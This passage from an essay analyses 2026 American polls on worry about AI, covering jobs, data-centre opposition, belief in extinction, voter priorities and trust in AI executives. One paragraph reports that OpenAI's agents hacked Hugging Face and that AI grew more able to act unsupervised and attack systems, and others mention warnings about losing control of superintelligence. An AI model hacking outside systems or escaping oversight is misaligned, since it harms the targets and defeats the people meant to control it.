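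*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows which age groups had become warier. The share of all Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and then stayed almost level, but age groups later moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%. Over the same two years, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Expected job losses are therefore a plausible reason for young people's growing concern, though the survey does not show a causal link.

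Data centres are another possible influence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports interviews with largely the same people in February and March and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years went from 42% to 40%, a change well within the margin of error.

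This complicates Lichtenberg's explanation. If anger about data centres had been spreading into a broader fear of AI, the same people should have become gloomier about AI's effect on the country, but by July they had not. Perhaps anger about data centres made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies once Coxon gave them a reason. The survey had no questions about extinction or trust in the companies, so it can't test this.

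People's answers about AI's effect on the country correlated at only 0.64 between the two interviews, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. Many people therefore changed their answers, even though the average hardly moved.

The effects of real events are harder to separate from the effects of coverage. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and Axios described huge advances over the previous year in AI's ability to act without supervision, attack computer systems and speed up AI research. These developments alone might reasonably have made a well-informed person more worried. But almost everyone learned about the hacking from the news, so it makes little sense to ask whether people reacted to the event or to the coverage. Researchers could instead ask whether a calmer account of the same event would have worried people less.

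Most Americans do not seem to have been following AI's progress closely. In YouGov's *AI* (spring 2026), 34% thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and only 37% expected it to be better a decade later. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. People who expect so little progress are not picturing superintelligence. Around four in ten Americans were concerned about AI or technology ending the human race in polls from the previous year, so some of them must have had a different danger in mind, such as a war or an accident involving fairly ordinary machines.

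Quinnipiac's September poll also suggests this. Coxon and Hubinger had stressed the loss of control over superintelligence, but after weeks of coverage, when people had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm themselves.

In earlier experiments, a single article or video usually changed people's opinions only a little, which also makes a large, sudden change in belief unlikely. However, none of those experiments tested weeks of coverage.

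The influence on politicians is easier to establish. Representative Don Beyer wrote that he hoped "warnings like these" would persuade his colleagues to act quickly on AI regulation, so he was clearly responding to them. Cruz's statement is more striking because he had been one of the strongest supporters of rapid AI development. But Sanders and Lieu were returning to earlier proposals, and calling a risk frightening does not commit a senator to voting for a law.

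It is also unclear how long the public's alarm lasted. On 5 November, YouGov asked *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026). The share expecting negative effects had already risen from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in the spring of 2026. The question does not mention extinction, so even a large change after September could reflect concerns about jobs or electricity bills.

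### Belief, priority and action

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most of those who thought extinction was likely, 25% of all voters, did not name AI.

These figures leave about 2% who both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen made AI a priority. The comparison is rough because of rounding, but people who expected extinction seem to have been only slightly more likely to treat AI as a leading issue. The figures also mean that most voters who put AI in their top two had other reasons, perhaps including jobs or data centres.

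Jain's headline said that the 25% "don't care", but the poll does not show that. These voters may care but doubt that any candidate could do much about superintelligence, or expect it to arrive long after the next election.

Rethink Priorities wanted to measure how much people think about AI when no question on extinction has prompted them, so it asked how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all. Worry was more closely associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good overall than with expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggested that people find losing a job easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and may feel more able to prepare for job loss.

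September's coverage may have changed people's priorities without changing their beliefs. Someone who had long thought AI might destroy humanity could have begun to treat the risk as urgent after hearing an Anthropic researcher say the same. Agenda-setting research would predict such an effect. But The Argument's poll and Gallup's poll on the country's top problem both predate the resignation, and pollsters in September asked about risk and policy but did not ask people to rank AI against other issues.

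In a discussion of The Argument's results, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to make AI a priority for voters. Jain compared AI to abortion in the United States. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular before the Supreme Court ended it in 2022, but only afterward did the polls show how much it would hurt Republicans. The comparison may not hold for extinction, because by the time that danger became real for voters, it could be too late for them to respond.

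SmarterArticles asks why people who say AI may destroy humanity keep using it. In the Yahoo News poll, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, while 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This is less contradictory than the article implies, because one person who stops using a chatbot doesn't noticeably reduce the chance of extinction. Supporting a law makes more sense, and in September 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

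Telling a pollster you support a policy takes little effort, though, and doesn't mean you will work for it. In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warned of extinction meant what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The suspicion expressed by critics of the coverage is therefore common but not the majority view. Believing that executives are sincere doesn't make people trust them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

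Americans have acted in large numbers against data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by Lichtenberg. That summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Residents who object to a data centre know where it will be, what it may do to their electricity bills and which officials can reject it, whereas people who fear superintelligence have to persuade national governments, perhaps including those of other countries, to restrain companies that may be thousands of miles away.
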